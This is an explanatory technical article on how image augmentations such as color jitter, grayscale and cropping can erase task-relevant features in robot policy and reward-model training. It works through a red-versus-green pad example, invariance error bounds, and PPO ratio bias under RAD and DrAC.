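# Augmentations that erase task-relevant features in reward and policy learning

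## Augmentation and what it teaches an agent to ignore

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning system on randomly altered copies of its data, such as photographs that have been darkened, cropped, mirrored or tinted. It became common in image classification, where mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change the correct label. It is now also routine in reinforcement learning and robot learning, where a system acts on camera images. Altered copies are easy to make, and a system trained on many versions of a scene depends less on the incidental details of any one version. Augmentation causes problems when the task depends on the altered property. If colors change at random throughout training, a robot told to use the red object may be unable to tell red from green.

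### A cup, a red pad and a green pad

In a hypothetical task, a robot arm must put a white cup on a red pad and not on a green pad of the same size and shape. A camera looking straight down at the table returns an image of 100 by 100 pixels. The cup is in the middle, the red pad is close to the left edge of the image, and the green pad is on the right. The pads swap places from trial to trial, so only color marks the goal.

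The robot's policy is the rule that maps images to arm movements. It can be learned by imitation, in which a person steers the arm and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded movements, or by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries different movements and receives a reward, a number that scores the result (here 1 if the cup is on the red pad and 0 otherwise). In a simulator, a few lines of code can compute the reward. On a real table there may be no such code, in which case designers often train a second network, called a reward model, to estimate the reward from the images, typically using human judgments or examples of success.

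Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward expected after taking it. In the picture above, carrying the cup left has a high Q-value and carrying it right has a low one.

All these networks can take raw pixels as input. A color image of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, and before training, a network does not distinguish the few hundred that belong to the red pad from the thousands that belong to the wood grain. Much of learning from images is finding out which numbers to use.

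### From random changes to invariance

Augmentation applies a random transform to a training image but leaves its target unchanged. The target might be the recorded arm movement or the Q-value the network should have predicted. The training step then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to that target. The next time the image comes up, it is altered differently but has the same target. A network whose output varies with the altered property will be wrong on most versions of the image, so training gradually removes that dependence.

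Augmentation teaches a network an invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes. For a network *f*, an image *x* and a transform *T*, this means *f(T(x)) = f(x)*. For example, the arm should still carry the cup left if the lamp over the table dims, and a policy invariant to brightness will do that.

No special machinery is necessary. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, presented a method named RAD that leaves the underlying algorithm alone and only alters the images. (One detail matters in practice. An agent often receives several consecutive frames at once, to judge speed, and RAD applies the same alteration to all of them so that the motion stays readable.)

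Some changes to the input should change the output in a known way. If the picture is mirrored, the red pad lies on the right, and the correct movement goes right as well. This property is called equivariance and is written *f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))*, where *T′* is the matching change to the action. To teach it, the designer has to change the target along with the image. Flipping the image but keeping the old target would train the arm to carry the cup left, where the green pad now lies. In *REKI*, Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues (2026) change both for a vision-language-action model, a network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. For half the samples in some of their training runs, they flip the images, reflect the robot's state and actions through the same plane, swap the two arms of a two-armed robot, and add a note to the prompt that the sample is a mirror image.

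### The usual transforms on one picture

Laskin and colleagues compared eight transforms: the first six in the table below, cutout, and a variant of cutout with colored patches. The padded shift comes from related work in reinforcement learning, and randomized textures come from simulators.

| Transform | Effect on the cup picture | What the designer treats as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Color jitter | Hue, saturation and brightness drift across the whole image; the red pad comes out orange, pinkish or dull | The exact color, and at high settings the color itself |
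| Grayscale | With some probability all color disappears; the pads become gray squares, identical if they were equally bright | Color |
| Random convolution | A randomly initialized filter layer scrambles color and texture; most outlines survive | Color and texture |
| Flip | Left and right change places | The side on which a thing lies |
| Rotation | A quarter turn sends the red pad from the left edge to the top or bottom | Orientation |
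| Crop | A random window of the image survives; a pad near the border may not | The border, and exact position |
| Padded shift | The image gains a margin, and a random crop then returns it to its old size; everything moves by a few pixels | Small displacements, and a thin strip at the edge |
| Cutout | A small black rectangle lands somewhere, at times on the cup or a pad | Any one small patch |
| Randomized texture | Table, cup and possibly pads take on marble, cloth or checks | Surface appearance |

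A transform's name doesn't indicate its strength, which can matter as much as its kind. For example, the robot-policy papers *MemoryVLA* (2025) and *GenPA* (2026) report hue shifts of up to 0.05 and 0.04. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) uses random crop by default in every experiment, but its color-jitter comparison sets hue to 0.2. On the usual scale, where 1 is a full turn of the color wheel, these settings are about 18, 14 and 72 degrees.

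The term "color jitter" covers both small and large hue shifts. Pure red and pure green are 120 degrees apart on the hue wheel, so shifts of up to 18 degrees always leave the red pad recognizably red. With shifts of up to 72 degrees, a red pad in one training image and a green pad in another can turn the same yellow.

Crops vary just as much. RAD takes an 84-by-84 window from a 100-by-100 frame, which keeps about 71% of the area. The window farthest to the right discards the leftmost sixteen columns of pixels. If the red pad lies in those columns, the network trains on an image that shows the cup and the green pad but not the red pad, and the target is still "carry left". *REKI* crops far less, with a scale between 0.95 and 1.

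The padded shift is a relatively mild augmentation. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, pad a 224-pixel image by 10 pixels on each side, repeating the edge pixels, and crop it back to 224. They chose 10 to match the proportion in DrQ, an earlier method that padded 84-pixel images by 4. The shift still cuts off part of the image whenever the image moves, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Better with Less*, call that loss of information inevitable with this transform. They propose a replacement that shrinks the image to fit the frame instead of cropping it.

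### Altering images and altering the simulator

Unlike the other entries in the table, randomized texture is usually applied inside a simulator. It is a form of domain randomization, which randomly varies a simulator's appearance or physics during training so that the policy transfers to the real world. Domain randomization can change properties that no image filter can, such as friction or the weight of the cup. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) excludes it on the grounds that augmentation works only on the rendered image, with no access to the simulator's internal parameters. Laskin and colleagues, however, count it as a simple form of augmentation.

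A simulator records which object is which, so a designer can give the table a new surface in every episode and leave the pads alone. Color jitter has no such record, so it recolors the table and the pads together. Randomization in the simulator is therefore more likely to preserve the color that the goal depends on, provided the designer exempts the pads.

### Why designers augment

In their survey, Ma and colleagues give two motives for augmentation. The first is sample efficiency, or learning a task from fewer trials. Trials are slow on a real robot and computationally demanding even in simulation, and augmentation can turn each stored image into many training examples. The second is generalization to places that look different from the training scene. A network trained on little data will learn to rely on whatever happened to accompany success. When Laskin and colleagues mapped where their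 networks' activity was concentrated, they found that the network trained without augmentation to control a simulated running cheetah was responding to stars in the background.

The clearest evidence of the effect's size comes from the same work's results on Walker Walk, a task in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and Q-values together, scored 42 from camera images after 500,000 simulator steps. Random crop alone raised the score about 22-fold. In the main comparison, RAD with random crop scored 918, against 948 for an agent that received the figure's joint positions and velocities instead of images.

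The ratio of 22 is so high partly because the baseline scored so low. Laskin and colleagues chose Walker Walk for this comparison because the baseline failed there entirely, and they report a fourfold gain for the wider benchmark. That is still a very large improvement from a few lines of code, which helps explain why the practice spread.

Augmentation is still in use. Marrie and colleagues use color jitter, mild crops and camera dropout, which randomly withholds the view from one or more cameras. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the appearance and layout of simulated tabletop tasks, they report that disabling camera dropout or the image augmentations lowers the success rate by more than 20 percentage points when the camera moves.

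Not every model gains as much. *RoboAtom* (2026) compares π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, with and without image augmentation. On the original LIBERO tasks, the model scored 96.85% with augmentation and 97.125% without. On LIBERO-Plus, it scored 84.77% with augmentation and 84.05% without. The differences are small and in opposite directions, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the model and the rest of the training recipe.

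### The transform list as a claim about the goal

Laskin and colleagues describe RAD as making "no additional assumptions about the underlying domain" beyond the fact that the agent works from pixels. This is a fair description of the code, but the transforms do make assumptions about the task. Random crop is safe on Walker Walk because, as Ma and colleagues point out about such tasks, the robot is in the middle of the image and the crop removes only background. This is not true of the cup picture, where the goal is at the edge. Laskin and colleagues also write that flips and crops in image classification inject "priors of invariance to translation and reflection". Such a prior is a designer prior, an assumption about what matters that enters training before the agent has seen any data or feedback.

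A list of transforms therefore assumes that certain features are irrelevant to the goal. This assumption holds only if each transform that keeps the training target unchanged also leaves the value of every action unchanged. Whether it does depends on the goal, which the list doesn't specify. Grayscale is harmless if the instruction is "put the cup on a pad", but if the instruction is "put the cup on the red pad", it removes the color the agent needs to identify the right pad.

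Designers can misjudge which features are irrelevant even when they think about it. Ma and colleagues list three "task-irrelevant" properties for a self-driving car, namely the style of the background buildings, the color of the car, and the number of people walking at the side of the road. Most drivers would consider the number of people relevant.

Often nobody reconsiders the augmentations for a new task. According to *RoboAtom*, the maintainers of OpenPI, a public code base for π0 and related models, said that the default augmentations for π0 and its variant π0-FAST came from historical settings, and that fine-tuning kept them for consistency with pretraining. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it is unrelated to whether a new task depends on color or on the edge of the frame.

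The cup-and-pads conflict already exists in a large training run. *MolmoB0T* (2026) presents robot policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomized lighting and textures plus image augmentations that include color jitter and random grayscale. One training task is to place an object on, for example, the red plate when the scene holds two receptacles that differ only in color. This task makes up 15% of the training mix for the tabletop arm, and its stated purpose is to train the model to attend to color.

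The main model completed this task in 60% of 1,000 simulated trials. A policy blind to color would have to guess between the two receptacles, so it could expect to succeed at most 50% of the time, even if it never dropped anything. The main model therefore still uses color to some degree. The success rate doesn't separate failures caused by the grayscale images from those caused by clumsy grasps.

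## When a transform erases information the goal needs

### The condition on Q-values

An augmentation that keeps the training target is safe if the altered image is worth exactly as much to the agent as the original, whatever the agent does next. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced DrQ, put this into an equation. They call a transform *f* optimality invariant if

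*Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a)*

for every state *s*, every action *a* and every setting *ν* of the transform, such as the number of pixels in a shift or the angle of a hue change. *Q* here means the true value, not a network's estimate of it.

This is stricter than requiring that the best action stay the same. Suppose a table holds a single pad, which gives a reward of 2 if it is gold and 1 if it is red. Recoloring the pad doesn't change what the arm should do, so a policy trained on recolored images would still act correctly, but a Q-network trained on them would misjudge the reward.

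A large hue shift can break the condition in the cup task if the robot has a second camera on its wrist, so close to the table that the pad under the cup fills the frame. The arm can release the cup, which ends the trial, or carry it to the other pad. Over the red pad, releasing has a Q-value of 1. A hue shift of 120 degrees makes the pad look green, and releasing over a green pad has a Q-value of 0, so the condition fails. A shift of 10 degrees only makes the red slightly orange, so releasing still has a Q-value of 1 and the condition holds.

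DrQ relies in two places on the condition that all altered copies of a state have the same true value. Its training target is the reward plus the discounted average of the Q-values of *K* altered copies of the next image, and it fits the network to that target on *M* altered copies of the current image. (*K* and *M* are both 2 in its simulated control tasks.) When the condition holds, the network's outputs for the copies are noisy estimates of one number, and averaging them reduces the noise. When it fails, they are estimates of different numbers, and a larger *K* makes the average steadier but no more accurate.

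The mistake also spreads, because reinforcement learning computes each Q-value partly from the Q-values of the states that follow. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) analyzes this by averaging a task's rewards and dynamics over all the transforms to get a symmetric version of the task. It then compares that version with the real one. Wherever the two differ, a single update of the Q-value has an error. Repeated updates carry the error to other states and, in the worst case, amplify it by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to each later step. With γ at 0.99, that factor is 100, though the amplification would be much smaller in a task as short as the cup task.

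Kostrikov and colleagues knew that many transforms break the condition. They note that flips and rotations preserve the label of a photographed object but would not preserve the reward in many reinforcement-learning tasks. They chose small shifts because these were simple and performed well. The condition is hard to check directly because nobody knows the true Q-values before training.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic transforms

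Research on equivariant networks, whose architecture guarantees a symmetry that augmentation only encourages, offers more precise terms. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) classifies each pairing of an input with a transform by whether the transformed input can occur in the task and, if it can, whether its true answer matches the one the symmetry predicts. An invariance predicts that the answer stays the same.

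| Type | Can the altered image occur in the task? | Does the true answer match the symmetry? | Wrist-camera example, if the output should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | A red pad becomes slightly dimmer |
| Incorrect | Yes | No | A red pad becomes green |
| Extrinsic | No | The task has no answer for it | A red pad becomes blue |

The same transform can fall into all of these classes, depending on the input. Turning a digit upside down leaves a 0 unchanged, turns a 6 into a 9, and turns a 4 into a shape that isn't a digit. A 120-degree hue shift is incorrect for the red pad but extrinsic for the green pad, which it turns blue.

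The type also depends on how much the camera captures. The overhead camera shows both pads, and color jitter shifts their hues together. A shift of 120 degrees yields a green pad and a blue pad, a combination that never occurs. No common shift can swap the two colors, because the originally red pad always stays 120 degrees behind the originally green one on the hue wheel. A network could in principle learn that relation and ignore the absolute colors, but not from the wrist camera, which provides no second color to compare.

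### The least error an invariant network can make

An orbit is the set of all inputs that the allowed transforms can produce from one input. An invariant network gives the same output for every input in an orbit, so if those inputs have different true answers, some of its outputs must be wrong.

For classification, the network does best by giving each orbit its majority label, the one with the most probability mass. The mass with any other label is what Wang and colleagues call the total dissent of the orbit:

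*k(orbit) = the minimum, over all labels y, of the probability that an input lies in the orbit and has a label other than y.*

The error rate of an invariant classifier is provably at least the total dissent added up over all orbits. (Formally, this sum is an integral over a "fundamental domain", a set that contains one representative of each orbit.) A sufficiently flexible invariant network can reach this bound.

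For regression, where the output is a number such as a reward, the constant prediction that minimizes squared error on an orbit is the mean of the true values in it. The remaining squared error is the variance within the orbit. The average of these variances, weighted by each orbit's probability, is the lower bound on expected squared error.

Suppose a reward model for the wrist camera is invariant to every hue shift. A hue shift can turn a red pad into a green one, so the model must output the same value *c* for both. If red pads have reward 1, green pads have reward 0, and the two are equally common, the model's mean squared error is ½(*c* − 1)² + ½*c*². This is smallest at *c* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If three quarters of the pads were red, the best output would be 0.75, which looks more confident but doesn't distinguish the pads any better.

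An agent that learns from this reward has no reason to look for the red pad. Releasing the cup over either pad gives a reward of 0.5, and discounting makes that reward slightly smaller if the agent carries the cup to the other pad first. The best policy under the collapsed reward is to release the cup over the first pad the agent reaches, which succeeds half the time.

A prediction of 0.5 also suggests that the outcome is random, even though color fully determines it. In *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) extended these bounds to networks that output confidence estimates. They found that a mismatch between a network's symmetry and the data's can worsen calibration, the agreement between estimated confidence and actual accuracy, and that it makes randomness in the data harder to distinguish from uncertainty due to the model. Someone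 who inspects the reward model's uncertainty could therefore wrongly conclude that the task is noisy.

The bounds match experiments fairly well. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on printed digits that was invariant to quarter turns and reflections. An upside-down 6 is a 9, and the two make up a fifth of the digits, so the theory predicts at most 90% accuracy. The classifier scored 92.5%, against 96.62% for an ordinary network, and was right on only 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s. It exceeded the predicted limit because in some fonts a rotated 9 isn't quite a 6, so the two weren't always in the same orbit.

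A similar test used a robot policy built to mirror its action whenever the image was mirrored. Mirroring is correct for one of the two tasks, stacking a triangle on a cube, but incorrect for the other, pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. If a fraction *c* of the trials are stacking trials, the policy can succeed on at most 0.5 + 0.5*c* of all trials. Its measured success rate stayed close to this limit as *c* varied, while an ordinary network's stayed roughly constant.

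### Transforms that leave the data

Extrinsic transforms add nothing to either bound, because images that never occur have zero probability. In practice they can help or harm.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that extrinsic transforms help. The networks received two pictures of three colored ducks and had to estimate how far the ducks had turned between them, in steps of 45 degrees. In one version, the camera viewed the scene from an oblique angle. Rotating such a picture doesn't produce the picture the camera would take of rotated ducks, so the transform is extrinsic. A rotation-symmetric network still beat an ordinary one, especially with little training data. An ordinary network trained on rotated copies of the pictures nearly matched the symmetric one, so the benefit extends to plain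 augmentation.

In the same experiment's incorrect case, the sign of the right answer flipped whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, which a rotation of the scene can change. Two of the eight possible answers, turns of 0 and 180 degrees, are the same after a sign flip. For the other six, half of a scene's rotated copies have one answer and half have the other. An invariant network gives every copy the same answer, so it can reach at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% accuracy, and the measured result agreed. Adding rotated copies to the training data hurt the ordinary network in this case as well.

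Extrinsic transforms can help because they constrain the model's output only on pictures that never occur. This does no direct harm, and it narrows the range of functions that training has to search. If the constraint resembles a real symmetry of the task, training also starts closer to the answer. For example, rotating a picture of ducks taken at an oblique angle roughly resembles rotating the ducks themselves.

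Augmentations can harm learning by removing the easiest cue. In 2023, Wang and colleagues gave a minimal example with four points in three-dimensional space, labeled by the sign of the third coordinate. A linear classifier can separate them using that coordinate. If the classifier must be invariant to the coordinate's sign, it can use only the other two coordinates, where the labels form a checkerboard and no linear classifier gets more than three of the four points right.

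Their robot version used the sorting task again, but with the two halves of the workspace in different shades of gray. The shades were divided into ten numbered bins, with odd bins used for the left half and even bins for the right, so a mirrored image never matched a real one. The mirroring policy could therefore succeed if it learned which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, against 99.5% for an ordinary network that could tell left from right directly. The overhead picture of the cup may be a similar case, because the relation between the two hues survives color jitter but is probably harder to learn than "red".

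### Three ways to impose an invariance

The bounds assume an exactly invariant network. Augmentation only pushes a network toward invariance, and how strongly depends on the training loss.

The most common method is to train on altered images with the loss *(Q(f(s, ν), a) − y)²*, where *f(s, ν)* is the altered image and *y* is the usual target computed from the reward and the next state. This loss compares the output for each version of an image with a shared target, not with the outputs for other versions. Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this implicit regularization and count RAD and DrQ as examples.

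A consistency penalty directly compares the network's outputs for the clean and altered images. The network learns the target on the clean image, and the loss has an extra term, *α(Q(f(s, ν), a) − Q(s, a))²*, that grows with the difference between the two outputs. The weight *α* sets the strength of the penalty. DrAC, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses penalties of this kind. The extra term doesn't include the reward, and a network that gave every image the same output would make it zero.

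Hu and colleagues show that the two methods' losses are the same up to a constant factor if the penalty compares the altered image's output with the target *y* instead of the network's own output on the clean image. Adding the penalty is then equivalent to training on altered images and including the clean one more often. A consistency penalty differs from such training because it compares the network's two outputs with each other.

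A contrastive loss trains the encoder, the part of the network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called a representation. *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure. Training makes two altered views of every image in a batch and scores the similarity of each first view to each second view by multiplying their representations together. It then converts the scores into probabilities and adjusts the encoder to raise the probability of the correct match, which is the other view of the same image. The encoder learns to give similar representations to views of the same image and different representations to views of different images.

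A feature that changes completely at random between views doesn't help the encoder match them, so the contrastive loss doesn't train it to represent that feature. Because the loss doesn't include reward, this is true even if the feature predicts reward. If the encoder is then frozen, a policy trained on top of it can't recover a hue that the representation lacks. Training a network to predict the target from altered images is less likely to erase color, because ignoring color increases the network's error wherever color still predicts the reward.

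### Red and green under hue jitter

In the wrist camera example, red pads have a hue of 0° and green pads 120°, the two are equally common, and jitter shifts the hue by an angle drawn uniformly from −δ to δ. After jitter, the red pads' hues are spread evenly from −δ to δ, and the green pads' hues from 120° − δ to 120° + δ.

Up to δ = 60° the two ranges don't overlap, so a network can identify the original color of every jittered pad. Beyond 60°, hues between 120° − δ and δ can come from either color. These hues make up (2δ − 120°)/2δ of each range. A network can do no better than chance on them, so the lowest possible error on jittered images is half that fraction, or (δ − 60°)/2δ. Past 120° the ranges also overlap on the far side of the hue wheel, and the lowest possible error becomes (δ − 90°)/δ.

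The last two columns below give the rewards that an ideal network would predict for clean, unjittered pads.

| Jitter range | Best possible error on jittered pads | Clean red and green after training on jittered images | Clean red and green under strict consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±18° | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| ±60° | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ±72° | 1/12 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ±90° | 1/6 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
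| ±120° | 1/4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ±180° | 1/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

A network trained on heavily jittered images can still learn the correct rewards for clean pads. At ±90°, even the best network gets one jittered pad in six wrong, but jitter never turns a green pad pure red. The network can therefore learn that hue 0° means a reward of 1, hue 120° means 0, and hues from 30° to 90°, which either color can produce, mean 0.5. A green pad can become pure red only once δ reaches 120°, and from there on the best prediction for a clean red pad is 0.5.

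But the safety margin shrinks well before that. The ambiguous zone starts 48 degrees from pure red at δ = 72° and 30 degrees from it at δ = 90°. A yellowish lamp could shift the hue of a real red pad part of the way to that zone, and a real network's output won't change as abruptly as the ideal one's.

A strictly enforced consistency condition fails much earlier. At δ = 60°, a red pad and a green pad can both turn into the same yellow at hue 60°. The outputs for clean red and clean green must each equal the output for that yellow, so they must equal each other, and the best value they can share is 0.5. Tamkin and colleagues call such a meeting point an "augmentation collision" and prove in general that if two inputs can be transformed into the same image, a fully invariant function must give them the same output.

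Even small shifts can cause a collision if the condition applies to every possible image. Hu and colleagues note that a Q-function unchanged by each of two transforms is also unchanged by one followed by the other. Seven shifts of at most 18° lead from red to green, so a Q-function unchanged by shifts of up to ±18° at every hue would ignore hue entirely. The table assumes instead that the condition compares only the original pads with their jittered copies. This is closer to what algorithms do, since they usually alter a stored image once.

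A penalty with a finite weight is also milder than the strict condition. Suppose an ideal network can assign any reward to any hue, δ is 72°, and the penalty moves both the clean and the altered outputs. The gap between the predictions for clean red and clean green is then 1/(1 + α/6), which is 0.86 at α = 1, 0.38 at α = 10 and 0.06 at α = 100. Hu and colleagues' version holds the clean output fixed while it computes the penalty, which would leave the ideal network's clean predictions at 1 and 0. In a real network the same weights produce both outputs, so changing one can still change the other.

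### Why a trained network may keep the feature

Tamkin and colleagues dispute the idea that augmentations exist to produce invariance. Enough repeated brightness shifts turn any photograph black or white, so a network fully invariant to them would have to treat all photographs alike. Networks trained with brightness shifts are useful, so their invariance must be partial. Similarly, anyone who wanted complete invariance to hue could convert every image to grayscale, but researchers usually don't, because color matters for many tasks, such as telling bird species apart.

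They propose feature dropout as an alternative explanation. A network tends to learn whatever feature solves the training problem most easily and neglect the rest. Damaging that feature in some images forces the network to learn others as well, and it still learns the original feature from the undamaged images.

To test this, they used small photographs with a digit, letter or shape drawn on top, plus an audio dataset built on the same principle. A "viewmaker" network generated the augmentations, learning to make the contrastive matching problem as hard as possible within a limit on how much it could alter each image. It often obscured the drawn symbol. A simple classifier trained on the resulting representations of the digit images nevertheless identified 94.3% of the digits and 69.3% of the photographed objects. With standard hand-designed augmentations, the figures were 86.7% and 58.8%.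 (The letter images gave a mixed result, with better accuracy on the letters and slightly worse accuracy on the photographs.)

The clearest support comes from a variant in which the viewmaker could not alter the drawn shape. Because this easy feature always stayed intact, the network learned little else. Accuracy on the photographs fell from 79.8% to 26.0%, while accuracy on the shapes fell only from 100% to 95.8%.

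Training with an incorrect transform therefore doesn't establish that the network ignores the feature. In the hue calculation, an ideal network trained with ±90° jitter still tells clean red from clean green. MolmoB0T's main policy trained with random grayscale and still did better at choosing between colors than a colorblind policy could have. The error bounds describe the limit of full invariance, and how close a particular network comes to that limit has to be measured.

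The objection has limits. All four datasets are synthetic, none involves an agent that acts, and the explanation requires the damaged feature to remain readable some of the time. That condition fails when hue jitter of ±180° is applied to every wrist-camera image, because the pad's hue is then never informative. The training signal also differs. The contrastive loss attaches no reward to a damaged image, but reward learning does when it keeps the original target. A red pad that jitter has turned green still has a reward of 1, so training on it raises the predicted reward for pads that really are green.

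## When scores fall because training is unstable

Augmentation can lower an agent's score even when the altered images still show everything the task needs. The random changes can disturb the learning algorithm so much that the agent never learns to use that information, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the transform erased a needed feature. The two causes need different fixes. If an agent sees only gray images, no algorithm can teach it to tell a red pad from an equally bright green one. But if the task never depended on color, a better algorithm may recover all of the lost score.

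### RAD's scores on three games

Laskin and colleagues tested RAD on three games from Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves a policy through a series of small updates. Each agent trained for 20 million steps on 100 or 200 levels and then played levels it had not seen. The scores below are means over three runs and are the same in the preprint and the published version.

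| Transform | BigFish, 100 levels | BigFish, 200 levels | StarPilot, 100 levels | StarPilot, 200 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 |
| Grayscale | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| Color jitter | 1.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 20.6 |
| Random convolution | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Flip | 2.3 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 20.7 |
| Rotation | 1.9 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 24.5 |
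| Cutout with colored patches | 2.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 24.5 |
| Crop | 5.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 24.3 |

On BigFish with 200 levels, all three color transforms cut the score by more than half. Size should matter more than color in this game, because the player's fish has to eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones, so the drop is weak evidence that the agent needs color. Rotation also did badly, but there is a simpler explanation for that. A quarter turn changes which way is up in the image, while the recorded action stays the same.

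Missing information does not easily explain the StarPilot results. With 100 training levels, grayscale lowered the score from 18.0 to 10.6, but with 200 levels it no longer lowered the score. Grayscale removes the same information from an image however many levels there are, so an agent that needed color should have done badly in both cases. Color jitter shows the same pattern, but random convolution still lowered the score by almost half with 200 levels.

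The third game, Jumper, showed only small differences. With 200 levels, the score was 6.0 without augmentation and between 5.2 and 5.9 with it.

A color transform can also lower the score on a task where color is irrelevant. In the comparison of transforms on Walker Walk, the two-legged walking task, random crop scored 920 alone, 849 when followed by grayscale, and 797 when followed by color jitter. Because the task doesn't depend on color, these losses must come from the transforms' effect on learning, if they aren't just noise.

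### The error in PPO's probability ratio

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a specific reason why altered images can disturb PPO. PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy and then updates the policy several times on that batch. After the first update, the new policy *π_θ* differs from the old policy *π_old* that chose the actions. PPO corrects for this by weighting each action by the ratio

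*π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)*.

It multiplies this ratio by the action's advantage *Â(s, a)*, an estimate of how much better the action was than the old policy's average. For actions drawn from the old policy, the expected result is

*Σ_a π_old(a|s) · [π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] · Â(s, a) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) · Â(s, a)*.

The old probabilities cancel, which leaves the expected advantage of the new policy. That is the quantity PPO wants to increase.

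According to Raileanu and colleagues, RAD puts the altered image *f(s)* into the numerator only. The sum then becomes *Σ_a π_θ(a|f(s)) · Â(s, a)*, which combines the policy's response to the altered image with advantages measured on the original one. The policy can respond differently to the two images, so this sum is a biased estimate of the objective PPO should maximize.

Suppose in the overhead picture, the old policy carries the cup left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Going left earns a reward of 1 and right earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are +0.2 for left and −0.8 for right. Before the first update, the new and old policies are identical, so both ratios should be 1 and the objective should be 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

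Now suppose color jitter causes the network to give each direction a probability of 0.5 on the altered image. The ratios become 0.625 for left and 2.5 for right, and the objective becomes 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3. PPO's estimate of the policy's performance has dropped even though the policy hasn't changed.

The error also interferes with the mechanism that keeps PPO's updates small. In a common setting, a good action stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a bad action stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. This works if the ratio measures only how far the policy has moved since it collected the batch, but with altered images the ratio also reflects how much the transform changed the network's output. If jitter raised the probability of left from 0.8 to 0.98, the ratio would start at 1.225 and PPO would learn nothing from that good action. In the earlier case,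 the bad action's ratio starts at 2.5, and PPO doesn't cap a bad action's ratio from above.

A mild transform should do less damage, because it hardly changes the output and the ratio stays close to 1. This may partly explain why cropping works in RAD while random convolution often doesn't.

It is unclear exactly what RAD computes. Laskin and colleagues write in their preprint that every use of the observation in PPO's loss receives the same augmentation. That would put the altered image in the ratio's denominator too, so the ratio would start at 1. The estimate would still be biased as the updates proceed, because the old policy chose its actions from the unaltered images, but the error would probably be smaller. The size of the error therefore depends on the implementation.

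### DrAC's two penalties

Raileanu and colleagues proposed DrAC, which computes PPO's objective on clean images only. The altered images appear in two separate penalties, one for the policy and one for the value function *V*, which predicts the total future reward from a state:

*G_π = KL[π_θ(a|s) ‖ π_θ(a|f(s, ν))]*

*G_V = (V_φ(s) − V_φ(f(s, ν)))²*

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are the same. The full objective is

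*J_DrAC = J_PPO − α_r(G_π + G_V)*,

where *α_r* sets the strength of the penalties. In the cup example, the policy's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 on the clean image and 0.5 and 0.5 on the jittered one, so *G_π* is about 0.19. With a weight of 0.1, this subtracts about 0.019 from the objective. The PPO ratios stay at 1.

Raileanu and colleagues tested DrAC against RAD on Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, with grayscale and random convolution as the transforms. They trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and plotted scores on new levels. RAD did much worse than PPO without augmentation, while DrAC did about as well as PPO or better. Both methods used the same transforms, so the difference came from how each algorithm used the altered images.

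On StarPilot, Laskin and colleagues found no loss from grayscale with 200 levels, but Raileanu and colleagues report that RAD hurt performance with the same number of levels and RAD's own grayscale code. The training runs differed in length, and perhaps in other details. Differences in training explain this disagreement more easily than missing color, which would have affected both groups' results.

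The gap was much smaller when each method used its best transform for each of the 16 games. RAD's mean test score was 131% of PPO's, and DrAC's was 138%. The ratio error therefore doesn't always ruin training.

### Interference that remains without the ratio error

Ko and Ok (2021), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison with agents trained on 200 levels with a single background. When the transform blacked out everything except a random rectangle of the image, RAD's training score, averaged over six games, was 28% of PPO's, and DrAC's was 108%. With random convolution on a different set of seven games, RAD's score was 98% of PPO's and DrAC's was 88%, so DrAC can still lose performance even though it avoids the ratio error.

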